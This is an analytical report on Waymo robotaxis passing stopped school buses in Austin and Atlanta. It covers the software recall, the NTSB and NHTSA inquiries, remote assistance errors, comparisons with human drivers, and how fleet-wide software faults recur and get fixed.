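Two lower figures from January look like incomplete or older totals. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* gave KXAN's count as at least 22 after the December 19 passing, one fewer than the total from the district's dates. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) gave 23 at the end of January, which was the total before January 12. The district's numbers also lag by a few days. It learned of three of the first 19 passings only after an email to Waymo on November 18, though the last of them had happened on November 14.

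Waymo's 12 citations are a different set from Austin's first 12 passings. Waymo counted only the citations it tied to the recalled fault and did not say which cities issued them.

Atlanta's count rose from six in December to nine by late January. Blad gave no dates for the additional three, but The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported in December that the latest passing was on November 11, so the three probably happened after that date. All these counts leave out passings that nobody recorded. The Los Angeles school district told Blad that it had no documented incidents, which is weak evidence that none occurred unless many of its buses carry cameras.

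### What caused the earlier passings

The first case of the recalled fault known to Waymo was on September 22, about a week after the August release had reached most of its cars. Austin's count of school-bus passings starts earlier, in the first week of school, which opened on August 19. If Waymo put the release on a few cars early, it might explain a passing in Austin in early September, but it cannot explain one in Atlanta in May.

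Some of Austin's 19 passings may also have had another cause. Waymo tied only 12 citations to the fault, and some of those may have come from Atlanta. So at least seven of the Austin passings had a different cause, unless Waymo had not finished analysing them when it filed the recall.

If all seven happened before September 25, the date of the earliest of the 12 citations, there were seven passings in the first five weeks of school, or about 1.3 a week, and 12 in the next seven weeks, or about 1.7 a week. The faulty release would then have made an existing problem only somewhat worse. If fewer than seven happened that early, some of the passings after September 25 must have had another cause too.

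In the videos, KXAN found that some cars did not stop for the bus at all. Others drove past the first of the bus's two stop arms and then stopped abruptly beside the bus, before the second. These cars probably recognized the signal too late. The recalled fault affected cars that had already stopped or were stopping, so it does not explain either kind of case.

In other videos, the car stopped briefly and drove around the bus seconds later, which does fit the recalled fault. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transportation for the Austin district, told Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, that the cars treat a school bus like a stop sign, where a driver may go on once the way is clear. But a car would look the same from outside if its software stopped for the bus and then lost track of the flashing lights.

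Waymo's account of the Atlanta incident on September 22 suggests a problem with perception. The company told KXAN that the bus was blocking the driveway its car was leaving, and that the flashing lights and the stop sign were not visible. This is plausible for when the car was waiting, because it was on the right side of the bus and the stop arm is on the left. But according to NHTSA, the car then crossed in front of the bus and drove down its whole left side. The stop arm should have come into view during that turn, though by then the car was in front of the bus, near students getting off, and had no good place to stop.

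If Waymo's account is right, the incident that led to the federal investigation may not have involved the recalled fault. A car that had not detected the bus's signals would not have been yielding to them, so it would have had no conflict between yielding and getting out of the bus's way. It could have been driving around what it treated as a large parked vehicle.

### Passings after November 17

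Five of Austin's first 19 passings happened after Waymo wrote to the district on November 5 that it had made "certain software updates". The district concluded that the updates were not working. But Waymo had only begun installing the fix that day, and the last of the five passings happened three days before every car had it. The five passings are therefore a reason to doubt what Waymo told the district, but they don't show that the finished fix failed.

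Later passings are better evidence. On December 1, a Waymo car drove past a bus that students were boarding and that had been stopped for nearly a minute with its red lights flashing, according to the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. The car had plenty of time to detect the lights if it was already nearby.

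Early on December 19, an adult and a child were crossing a street in south Austin as a school bus approached. The Independent described a Waymo car that seemed to slow down but not fully stop while the two crossed in front of it. Blad described a passing on that date in which the car moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to the waiting bus. A car that slows for a bus and then drives on behaves much like the cars in the recall. Without data from the car, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the remedy failed or another error caused the same movement.

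A rough comparison of passings in Austin does not show that the November fix reduced them. The district put the earlier rate at 1.5 passings a week. There were about eight weeks between November 17 and January 14, and if school holidays took up three of them, the old rate would have produced about eight passings. The cameras recorded six. Even if the fix had made no difference, there would be about a three in ten chance of recording six or fewer.

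The next two months look better. If the 25th ticket was for January 14, the district had issued no ticket for a later passing by early March. At 1.5 passings a week, about 11 more would have occurred in that time. Some tickets may not have been issued yet, but a gap this long is very unlikely to be chance. Something had probably changed by then, perhaps the software, the remote assistance agents' work, or where and when the cars drove.

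### The tests with Austin's buses

In early December 2025, Hafezizadeh offered Waymo school buses and a parking lot for testing. Waymo brought two cars, and the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers. The tests lasted four hours, and Hafezizadeh said his staff did everything Waymo's staff asked for.

Waymo later described this work to The Independent as a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that Waymo was also trying to improve how its cars recognize the signals. It would have had little reason to record the lights of seven buses if the only remaining problem had been how the cars prioritized waiting against moving out of the way.

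Software that compares images over a second or two can detect flashing that a single image might miss, but a passing truck, low sun or a different flash rate could make detection less certain. Buses from several manufacturers would give engineers examples of different flash rates.

Hafezizadeh told Ekbatani that Waymo had "another two or three violations" after the tests. This does not show that the tests were useless, because engineers would have needed time to improve the software with the new recordings, check it and install it on the cars. A parking lot also lacks much of what makes a real stop difficult, such as traffic in several lanes, children near the road and a bus that is partly hidden until the last moment.

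### The wrong answer on January 12

On January 12, 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., an Austin school bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the westbound bus was in the right lane, with its red lights strobing and two stop arms extended on the driver's side. The street had two lanes in each direction and an eastbound left-turn lane, with nothing dividing the two directions. The weather was clear, the road was dry and it was daylight.

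An empty Waymo car was approaching from the opposite direction, in the left of the two eastbound through-lanes. The events happened in this order:

1. The Waymo car stopped for the bus, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three passenger vehicles passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent a prompt to remote assistance, which asked whether this was a school bus with active signals.
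4. Another passenger vehicle passed the bus in the right eastbound lane.
5. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.
7. The passenger vehicle behind the Waymo car also drove past the bus.

Six vehicles, five of them driven by humans, passed the bus without hitting anyone. Three of the human drivers were travelling in the same direction as the bus, where the duty to stop is clearest. When the Waymo car pulled away, the driver behind it may have thought it was legal to go.

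On Oltorf Street, the system could not determine whether the bus was showing its signals, and the agent's answer removed the reason to wait. In the recalled fault, the software instead gave priority to moving out of another vehicle's way. The fix changed that priority, so it could not have prevented the Oltorf Street passing.

The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered wrongly, and the preliminary account does not describe what the agent saw or how long the agent had to answer. An agent who saw only a still image might have seen the lights between flashes, although the stop arms should have been visible. The agent may also have seen other vehicles passing the bus and inferred that the bus's signals were off. The view may also have been poor because the bus was on the far side of a wide street.

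It is also unclear how much weight the car's software gave to its own evidence after an agent answered. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose the software asks about 1,000 buses that it correctly considers 90 percent likely to have active signals, so 900 of them do. Agents wrongly answer "No" for 18 of the 900 (2 percent) and rightly answer "No" for 98 of the other 100. Of the 116 buses that get a "No", 18 have active signals, or about one in six.

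In this example, an agent who is right 98 percent of the time is not reliable enough to overrule the car, because the car had already calculated that the signals were almost certainly active. Waiting does little harm, so the car could ask a second agent or stay put until its sensors detected that the stop arms had folded in. If the system had estimated only a 10 percent chance that the signals were active, the agent's same "No" would have been wrong about once in 440 times. Waymo has not published how it combines an agent's answer with the car's sensor data.

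Two days later, a Waymo car passed another Austin school bus, this one on a special-needs route. The NTSB does not say whether remote assistance was involved. It opened its investigation on January 23, according to Blad, with the school district and Waymo as parties. It is also examining the similar incidents in Austin. By September 2026 it had not added findings to its preliminary account of March 3 or determined a probable cause.

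### NHTSA's recall query

On November 6, 2026, almost a year after Waymo finished installing the fix, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006. It covers 2,895 vehicles, 172 fewer than the recall, perhaps because some cars had left the fleet. In the opening document, quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency wrote that "a majority of incidents" had occurred after the remedy date. NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

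The blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), by Bot Mutiny, reports that the document lists eight traffic citations from the Austin district and keeps both Waymo's own count of incidents and the total confidential. It is unclear why the document lists eight citations when the district had issued 25 tickets. The eight may be only those that NHTSA received separately from Waymo's reports.

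The Austin and Atlanta districts had recorded 34 passings by the end of January 2026, of which nine probably came after the fix. Austin recorded 19 before November 17 and six after it. Atlanta recorded six before that date and three more that probably came after it.

NHTSA must therefore have used other reports, a longer period or both. According to NPR, it asked Waymo in December 2025 to document similar incidents by January 20, 2026. Waymo's own monitoring can also find passings that no bus camera recorded. If NHTSA's total includes all 25 earlier passings that the districts recorded, at least 26 happened after the fix. That would be 17 more than the two districts probably recorded between the fix and the end of January.

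The fix could have reduced the rate of passings even if most of them came after it. Suppose Waymo cars passed two buses a week during 13 school weeks before the fix and one a week during 30 school weeks after it. The rate would have halved, yet 30 of the 56 passings, or 54 percent, would have come after the fix. To measure the effect, NHTSA would need to divide the number of passings in each period by the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered.

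The agency could also find through its recall query that the remedy corrected the recalled fault but other errors continued, such as missed signals or wrong answers from remote assistance agents. According to Bot Mutiny, which cites TechCrunch, the agency can demand a new or expanded recall after such a query if the original fix fell short.

Waymo told Reuters that it had made "significant improvements" to its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. It did not describe the improvements, so outsiders cannot tell whether it changed the software, the instructions to its remote assistance agents, or both. Bot Mutiny could not check the claim about citations.

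The claim is meaningful if accurate, because Austin's schools were probably open for around 24 weeks between March and early November, and at its autumn 2025 rate Waymo would have received about 36 citations there in that time. But the claim covers only citations, and Waymo's first known event from the recalled fault did not lead to one. The company could settle much of the doubt by publishing how many passings its own monitoring has found since March.

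Waymo's claim and the majority NHTSA reported can both be true, because many of the later incidents may have happened between mid-November and March, after the recalled fault was supposedly fixed but before the later improvements had taken full effect. NHTSA is separately investigating a Waymo car that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, but that collision did not appear to involve a school bus.

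### Do Waymo's cars do better than human drivers?

When Waymo announced the recall in December 2025, it said the November update had improved its cars' performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers", according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing school buses*. On January 23, 2026, after at least five more passings in Austin, Peña said Waymo was confident its performance there was "superior to human drivers". Waymo's Safety Board had reviewed rates of illegal passing by human drivers before it decided on the recall, but neither statement included those rates.

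Waymo offered figures only on collisions. It claims 92 percent fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and NPR reported that two independent analyses support its claim to be safer than human drivers. But these figures compare crashes in all kinds of driving, and encounters with school buses are a tiny part of that. A car could hit pedestrians less often than the average driver and still be worse at waiting for school buses.

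A fair comparison would use the number of illegal passings per encounter with a school bus whose signals are active. Peña said Waymo's cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" but gave no exact number. Suppose there are 3,000 encounters a week and cameras record two illegal passings, or one in 1,500. If only a fifth of the encounters involve a bus with active signals, and cameras record only a third of the passings, the rate would be six in 600, or one in 100. Waymo's public statements do not rule out either rate.

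The figures for human drivers have a similar gap. The National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services estimates that drivers in the United States illegally pass stopped school buses 42 million times a year, or about 230,000 times per school day. The association bases this on a one-day survey in which bus drivers count the vehicles that pass them illegally, and scales the count up to a 180-day school year. The survey does not count the drivers who stop, so it cannot be used to calculate a rate per encounter.

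NewsNation reported that Austin's school district had mailed more than 6,700 citations to all drivers since August 2025. At that point, the district's cameras had recorded 19 passings by Waymo cars, or about one in 350. Waymo's cars passed stopped buses less often than average only if they made up more than one in 350 of the vehicles that met those buses, but neither Waymo nor the district has published that share.

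Even doing slightly better than the average driver would be a modest achievement, because that average includes people who are drunk, in a hurry or looking at their phones. A driver who knows the law and is paying attention very rarely passes a stopped school bus. Waymo's cars also passed buses for reasons that apply to few human drivers, such as a wrong answer from a remote worker in another state.

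Four human drivers passed the school bus on Oltorf Street before the Waymo car did, and the Waymo car had been the first to stop. This shows how badly people can drive around a school bus. But the NTSB chose that morning because a Waymo car had broken the law, so it is not a random sample of human or Waymo driving.

About 98 percent of the drivers whom the Austin district cited once did not receive a second citation in the first semester, according to FOX 7 Austin. Waymo received more than 20 citations. At first sight, this suggests that Waymo's software, unlike human drivers, does not improve after a ticket.

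The comparison is unfair to Waymo, because one company receives the tickets for a whole fleet of cars, each of which may meet several school buses a day. The 98 percent figure is also weaker evidence of learning than it appears. If a driver meets 20 more stopped buses in the semester after a citation and illegally passes them at the same rate as before, say one in 1,000, the chance of a second citation is about 2 percent. So 98 percent of such drivers would avoid a second citation even if they had learned nothing from the first.

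Some evidence suggests that the cameras have changed how people drive in Austin. Hafezizadeh told Ekbatani that the district used to have 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year and now has a little over 7,000, with fewer repeat offenders. But NewsNation's figure of more than 6,700 covers only the period since August. If the 7,000 also covers only part of a school year, the yearly total may not have fallen. NewsNation also reports that the district installed the cameras in 2016, while Ekbatani reports 2024.

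The repeat citations do show that Waymo went months without correcting a mistake that a ticketed driver can stop making the next morning. Waymo knew by October that its cars were passing school buses more often, but its cars in Austin were still doing so in mid-January, after a software update, a recall and a day of tests with the district's own buses.

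## Why one fault recurs across a driverless fleet

Many of the tickets Waymo received in autumn 2025 for passing stopped school buses came from a fault in software that 3,067 vehicles were running, whereas such a ticket normally concerns one driver's mistake. A software fault like this recurs because every car has it, the fleet drives far enough to meet rare conditions often, and nobody on board stops the error.

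### The same weakness in every car

If a hundred human drivers came up behind a pickup hanging off a tow truck at an angle, some would brake early, others would change lanes and a few might hit it. A hundred cars with the same software are much more likely to do the same thing. Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* quotes Philip Koopman, the engineering professor, as saying that with computer drivers "you lose the independence of every driver reacting differently". Engineers call the result a common cause failure, because many failures that look separate have one source.

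Cars that share a fault don't necessarily fail every time they meet the condition that triggers it. The number of failures per mile depends on how often they meet that condition and how often the software then fails. The towed pickup in Phoenix was extremely rare, but the software failed in both of the cars known to have come up behind it in its lane. Cruise's cars met articulated buses every day, but the software caused a collision only when positions and timing matched closely. Waymo's cars often met stopped school buses and drove past some of them.

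### How many repeats to expect

A simple formula gives the expected number of events before a fix:

N = λ × m × T

Here λ is the number of events per mile, m is the number of miles the fleet drives per day, and T is the number of days until the company has installed the fix.

Waymo linked 12 school bus citations to the fault, all from the 50 days between September 25 and November 14, 2025. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, which comes to about 14.3 million miles in 50 days. λ is therefore roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles, or one every four days across the fleet. A person who drives 13,000 miles a year would take about 90 years to drive 1.2 million miles.

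Two million miles a week is also about as much as 8,000 such people drive. One of them with a habit that led to a citation every 1.2 million miles would probably never be cited for it, but if all 8,000 had the habit, they would get about 87 citations a year.

The calculation reproduces the same 12 citations used to estimate λ, so it shows the scale of the problem but is not a test. A test would estimate λ from the first few weeks and compare the forecast with the weeks that followed. λ is also an average over every mile, so the rate on school-day mornings must have been much higher.

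Citations undercount the events, too. If there were ten passings for every citation, the fleet passed a bus illegally about every ten hours.

The formula is more useful for showing that a company has to fix faults faster as its fleet grows to keep the number of repeats steady. NHTSA put Waymo's total at just over 100 million miles in July 2025, and Waymo (2026) reported 270 million autonomous miles in September 2026. If both totals count the same kind of mile, the fleet averaged about 2.7 million miles a week over that period. At that pace, the same fault would produce a citation every three days, and Waymo would need to fix it in 37 days instead of 50 to keep the total at 12 citations.

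### Events that arrive together

The formula gives an average, but the events are not necessarily independent, as the two collisions with the pickup show. Suppose λ for that fault was one per 10 million miles and Waymo's fleet was driving 20,000 miles a day in December 2023. The fleet would have driven about 28 miles in the two minutes between the collisions. If the events were independent, the chance of another collision in that time would be about three in a million.

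The second collision happened because the tow truck drove on after the first with the same load at the same angle, along roads that other Waymo cars were using. The number of collisions then depended on how many Waymo cars came up beside the truck before it left the area, which has little to do with the average collision rate over millions of miles.

Freeway construction produced larger clusters. Waymo recorded one car driving past ramp closure signs onto a closed freeway in Phoenix on April 11, 2026, and five more on April 19. On May 18, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Twelve of these 13 events happened on two days. Each Waymo car that arrived at a closure encountered the same signs or cones and ran the same software.

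Clusters also make a clean record less reassuring. If a fleet averages two events a month and they arrive independently, the chance of a month with none is about 14 percent. If they always arrive in pairs, with the same monthly average, that chance rises to 37 percent. A company could easily mistake a month without events for evidence that a fix had worked.

In *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) listed other circumstances that affect many cars at once, such as floods, clock changes, holiday costumes and coordinated attacks on a security weakness. They added that a new defect can do more harm before it is fixed than companies may assume, if hundreds of cars meet the condition that triggers it on the day it first appears. In a similar case, at least two Waymo cars drove over exploding fireworks and one caught fire, according to Entrepreneur's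 *Waymo has nearly 4000 cars on the road*.

### Could the first car have warned the second?

The first Waymo car in Phoenix had about two minutes to warn the second, and a message between cars takes seconds. Waymo did not describe such a warning in its recall report, and sending a useful one would have been harder than it sounds.

To warn the second car, the first would have had to register the contact, and light contacts can go unnoticed. Waymo did not learn for about two months that one of its cars had damaged a chain at a Phoenix parking lot in 2025. The warning would also have needed a location, which would soon have been out of date, since a tow truck travelling at 10 metres per second covers 1.2 kilometres in two minutes. The second car would also have needed an instruction that worked around the fault. Its sensors had probably detected the pickup already, so a message that it was nearby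 would have added little, but an order to keep well clear of every towed vehicle might have helped.

A simpler warning could work without most of this. After any unexplained contact, every car within a couple of kilometres could leave more room around large vehicles for ten minutes. Most of these alerts would be unnecessary, because other drivers often hit Waymo's cars through no fault of the software, but a few minutes of extra caution would do little harm.

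Published examples of hazard sharing mostly concern places rather than moving objects. Waymo's *Partnering with Waze to help cities patch their potholes* (2026) describes a pilot that sends the cars' pothole reports to city officials, and Fox News' *Waymo teams up with Waze to spot potholes faster* says the data also alert other drivers. A pothole stays in place for weeks, so there is plenty of time to share its location.

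Floods allow less time to respond, and Waymo has responded to one within a day. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove into it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed, the company changed its maps and weather rules the same day so that cars would avoid faster roads at risk of flooding. The restriction covered all 3,791 vehicles, so Waymo can change how its whole fleet drives within hours of one car's mistake. It is unclear whether it could do so in two minutes, without a person reviewing the event first.

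### What a safety driver adds

Safety drivers make failures across a fleet more independent, because each car has a different person watching the road even though all the cars share the same software fault. If safety drivers corrected 19 out of 20 errors in time, the expected number of events would fall to a twentieth, which in Waymo's case means from 12 citations to 0.6.

When a safety driver brakes because the car is about to pull away from a school bus, the system can also log the takeover and the sensor data from that moment, and engineers can look for the cause. If safety drivers correct 19 errors out of 20, there is a 77 percent chance that the first five errors all end as near misses. The company could then learn of the fault, and perhaps fix it, before it did any harm.

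Koopman (2018) writes in *Software Risk and Autonomy* that a safety driver must know how the car normally behaves, notice when it behaves differently, and react in time. The school-bus fault would have been an easy case. If a stationary car pulls away at 2 metres per second squared and the driver takes a second to start braking at twice that rate, the car stops after about 1.5 metres. Koopman's harder example is a car that suddenly turns left into oncoming traffic, where a one-second reaction may be too slow.

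People also stop paying attention. Seven months after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, Koopman argued that lapses by a lone safety driver are to be expected. A company therefore has to show that its drivers are alert, that they have time to respond and that control passes to them properly. An alert driver can also make the same mistake as the software, as the safety driver in Google's car did with the bus in 2016.

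Published figures do not show how many crashes safety drivers prevent. For years California required companies to report disengagements, when the automated system hands over control or a person takes it. But the counts mix harmless takeovers with ones that avoided a crash, and they depend on how cautious the driver is and where the company tests. Some takeovers also come too late. NHTSA's 2024 investigation of Waymo included incidents in which the system disengaged only moments before the incident.

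A safety driver might not have caught the school-bus fault before the release reached driverless cars. If Waymo's test fleet drove 100,000 miles with the August software, and the fault occurred as often as the citations suggest, the chance of seeing it even once would be about 8 percent. If there were ten passings for every citation, the chance would be 57 percent. Supervised testing is good at revealing common faults, but this one came up often only because the fleet drives two million miles a week.

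In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo whether a test driver was supervising the car each time one passed a stopped school bus, how the company first learned of each incident, and whether each software change went to supervised or unsupervised cars. The answers would show what the test drivers had seen, if anything.

### What takes the safety driver's place

Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that existing safety standards carry assumptions from when a person supervised the vehicle, and that removing the person greatly widens what the designers must handle. In a robotaxi, several substitutes share that person's work, but none of them watches every car all the time.

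Field monitoring comes closest, and it gave Waymo its first known case of the school-bus fault. But a company can detect a fault this way only if it searches for the right signs. If the software never registered that a stop arm was out, a log search for cars that passed an extended stop arm would miss the event, unless a second program checked the video independently.

Monitoring is also slow to reveal a fault that makes an existing problem worse. Suppose a fleet normally passes two school buses a week and a new release doubles that to four. Four passings in the first week would be weak evidence of a change, because a fleet with the old rate would have four or more in about one week out of seven. After four weeks there would be 16 passings instead of the eight expected at the old rate, a difference that would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. Such a delay may explain why Waymo's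 engineers did not identify the school-bus fault until October.

Simulation can repeat a situation thousands of times, cheaply and without endangering anyone. But as Koopman pointed out in 2018, it covers only what somebody has thought to test. Cruise and Google both examined thousands of variations of their bus collisions only after the collisions had happened.

Outside cameras don't depend on the company, but they revealed Waymo cars passing stopped school buses in Austin only because the school district already used them to ticket human drivers. No similar camera system exists to catch cars that misjudge utility poles or towed trucks, and even in Austin someone had to look for Waymo cars in the videos before they were of any use.

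Complaints are a good way to find defects in ordinary cars, because an owner whose brakes fail will tell someone. But a robotaxi often has nobody in it. The two Waymo cars that hit the pickup, the one that hit the pole, and the one that passed a school bus on Oltorf Street in January 2026 were all empty. When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation, its summary listed only the television story, with no complaints from the public or reports from Waymo.

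Remote assistance is the only substitute that can affect a car's behaviour during an event. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or about one for every 43 cars. That is too few to supervise the cars, so agents generally help only when a car requests it.

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman lists four requirements for remote assistance. The car must detect when it needs help, the agent must understand the scene, the agent must have enough time and control to solve the problem, and agents must rarely make mistakes that the car cannot correct. He considers the first especially difficult because machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The recall reports for the bus, the pickup and the pole mention no request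 for help, and apparently nothing in the software's wrong predictions would have triggered one. An agent contacted when those cars needed to brake would have been too late anyway, since understanding a scene can take tens of seconds.

Lowering the threshold for sending a request would produce more requests than agents could answer. If 3,000 cars each sent one request an hour and each answer took 30 seconds, an average of 25 agents would be busy. At three requests an hour from each car, 75 agents would be needed, which is more than Waymo has on duty.

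San Francisco's power cut of December 20, 2025, caused such a shortage. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to *Waymo updates fleet in response to Bay Area outage chaos*. But many cars first asked an agent for confirmation, O'Kane (2025) reported in *Waymo explains why its robotaxis got stuck during the SF blackout*. The requests formed a backlog, and hundreds of cars stood still and blocked traffic. The power cut had put the whole local fleet in the same situation at once, and the cars shared the same agents. A safety driver in each car would have had only one intersection to deal with. Waymo's update sends the cars information about regional outages, which should reduce the number of requests.

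How often agents step in is not public. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies in early 2026, and they refused to answer (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). All seven claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) states that the car does not rely solely on an agent's answer and keeps using its own sensors. The Office of Senator Markey doubted the companies' claim because a car acted on a wrong answer in the Oltorf Street case. That case shows that cars sometimes follow bad advice, but not how often they reject it.

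### Do new kinds of failure keep appearing?

If a fleet repeats each fault only until it is fixed, the total harm depends on how many different faults there are. *Edge cases* is the industry's term for unusual situations that the designers did not prepare for. Tech Brew (2026) gives an example from Ed Olson, chief executive of the robotaxi company May Mobility: a person walking down the street with a disco ball.

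Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that a company may never make its cars acceptably safe by driving them and fixing each failure, because the distribution of rare events may have a "heavy tail". Each kind of event in the tail is so rare that a company may never see it, but there are so many kinds that together they cause much of the risk. His slides from the same year compare two hypothetical worlds. In both, a car meets one dangerous surprise every million miles, and the company tests for a billion miles and fixes everything it finds.

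| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during testing | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| How many kinds the testing reveals | Nearly all, about 10 times each | About 1 percent |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Very many, if the fixes work | 1.01 million |

If there are 100,000 kinds, a billion miles of testing and a thousand successful fixes improve safety by 1 percent. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the assumed number of kinds, which nobody has counted on real streets.

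A company could estimate how many kinds of failure are possible by checking how often its failures repeat. If there were 100 kinds, almost every failure found late in testing would resemble an earlier one, whereas with 100,000 kinds, nearly all would be new. Statisticians estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new kind from the share of past events whose kind has appeared exactly once. Waymo presumably has the data for this, covering near misses as well as crashes, but has not published such a figure.

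The public record contains both patterns. The angled pickup has not recurred in any known crash, and flooded roads and freeway closures led to new recalls in 2026. But the collisions with chains and the school-bus passings kept repeating. Recalls are poor evidence of whether faults repeat, because a company files one for each fault and a list of them will look varied either way.

Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that rarity in the training data is what matters, and that ordinary things can form unfamiliar combinations. His argument can therefore apply to school buses and utility poles, even though neither is rare. For example, two scenes can both contain a person, a pole and a stop sign but require different driving. A car should stop and then go if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the fixed pole of a stop sign, but if a construction worker is holding the pole,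 the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign round.

This makes the argument more realistic but harder to test. Koopman holds that any mistake by a car without an equipment fault is by definition an edge case. If so, another mistake is not evidence that edge cases are numerous, because it would be called an edge case whether they were numerous or few.

One correction can also remove many kinds of failure. Waymo's school-bus fix made the cars stay stopped regardless of what the software predicted about other vehicles, so it covers wrong predictions that nobody has seen yet. Koopman's slides describe a more general version, in which a complex "doer" drives and a much simpler "checker" steps in when the car leaves a safe range. A checker that braked whenever the measured gap to an object was closing too fast might have prevented the collisions with the bus and the pickup without having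 to account for joints or tow trucks. It is less clear that it would have helped with the pole, because it might have relied on the same perception system that gave the pole a low damage score. Koopman considers perception the hardest part to check.

### One lesson for every car, or one error in every car

Waymo (2023) presents shared software as an advantage because updates improve every car, "as if a driving lesson for one teaches the whole fleet". A human driver who narrowly misses a child beside a school bus may drive more carefully for years, but the city's other drivers learn nothing from it, and new drivers start from the beginning every year.

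The best example in Waymo's favour is from April 2026, when one empty car made a mistake on a flooded road and Waymo changed where 3,791 vehicles would drive that same day. By Waymo's own estimate, its cars have also prevented 841 crashes with injuries. A fleet can repeat some errors and still cause less harm overall than the drivers it replaces.

The opposing argument is that every car can repeat an error until it is fixed, and that the fix itself may be unreliable. Koopman, Kane and Black warn that a correction can introduce a new fault, and that miles driven before a change are weak evidence of safety after it. The August 2025 release, for example, introduced the school-bus fault. In his later essay, Koopman adds that retraining may fail, and cites the tests with Austin's buses. That example is weaker now, because Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026.

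Which side is right about a particular fault depends heavily on how long a working fix takes. Suppose a fleet passes stopped school buses five times as often as human drivers until the fix, and a tenth as often afterwards. If the fix takes two months, the fleet passes as many stopped buses that year as human drivers would in 11 months, slightly fewer than they would in the full year. If it takes four months, the fleet passes as many as human drivers would in almost 21 months.

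Before it has a fix, a company can also reduce repeats by keeping its cars away from the condition, which lowers m in the formula. Waymo did this for floods, and it restricted freeway driving after the April events in Phoenix. It lifted that restriction after making changes meant to improve how the cars respond to closures, and the seven Bay Area cars drove into closed lanes the following month.

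Austin's school district had demanded the same kind of restriction during school-bus hours. FOX 7 Austin reported that Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined. Waymo had already installed its fix in every car and presumably expected the passings to stop, but they continued into January.

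## How long each fix took to reach every car

Waymo finished installing the corrected software on November 17, 2025, 56 days after the first school-bus passing that it later traced to the recalled fault. Three days later, Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at school-bus times. After its 2023 bus collision, Cruise updated its whole fleet in two days. Most of the difference comes from the time before Waymo decided to install an update.

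### The four timelines

The table counts days from the first event that the company attributed to the fault.

| Recall | First car updated | Every car updated | Company decided to file | Recall report filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articulated bus (Cruise) | 2 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| Towed pickup (Waymo) | 9 | 32 | 58 | 64 (date on form: 67) |
| Utility pole (Waymo) | 8 | 16 | 15 | 20 |
| School buses (Waymo) | 44 | 56 | 71 | 77 (date on form: 79) |

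For the pole, Waymo finished installing the software on day 13, and the last cars switched to the new map by day 16.

Two of the filing dates are slightly uncertain. NHTSA acknowledged the report on the towed pickup before the date on the report's form. The school-bus form is dated December 10, 2025, but *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025), a copy of NHTSA's data, lists December 8 as the day the report arrived. The date on a form probably changes when the manufacturer revises it. Two versions of Waymo's later report on freeway construction zones are dated June 17 and July 2, 2026, while NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) dates the original to June 12. If the earlier dates are right, Waymo met the five-working-day deadline each time.

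The table starts counting only after something has gone wrong and the company has found out, so it leaves out the time a problem went undetected. The weakness behind the pole crash may have been on the road for 26 months before the count began. In the recall over gates and chains, the first collision happened in December 2022, and Waymo released the software that reduced such collisions 23 months later, in November 2024.

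### Where the time went

Before a fix reaches every car, the company has to notice the problem, find the cause, write a change, check that it works without causing new problems, and install it. None of the four recall reports gives a date for each step, but the school-bus report gives enough information to divide the time into rough stages.

Waymo took 38 days, from September 22 to October 30, to notice that its cars were passing school buses more often, find the cause, write a correction and decide to send it out as a hotfix. The first car received it six days later, presumably after validation. Installation took another 12 days.

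Waymo could therefore have saved the most time in the first 38 days. Skipping validation would have saved at most six days. If those 38 days had been cut to 19, the last car would have had the fix on October 29 instead of November 17. At one citation every four days, Waymo would have received four or five fewer citations.

It is unclear how much of the 38 days Waymo spent noticing the fault and how much it spent diagnosing it. The company says only that it did the analysis and wrote the new code in "October 2025". Its monitoring had picked up the September 22 event, but the company only later linked it to this fault. NHTSA's investigation, which began on day 25, gave Waymo another reason to look, and Waymo decided on the hotfix 13 days later.

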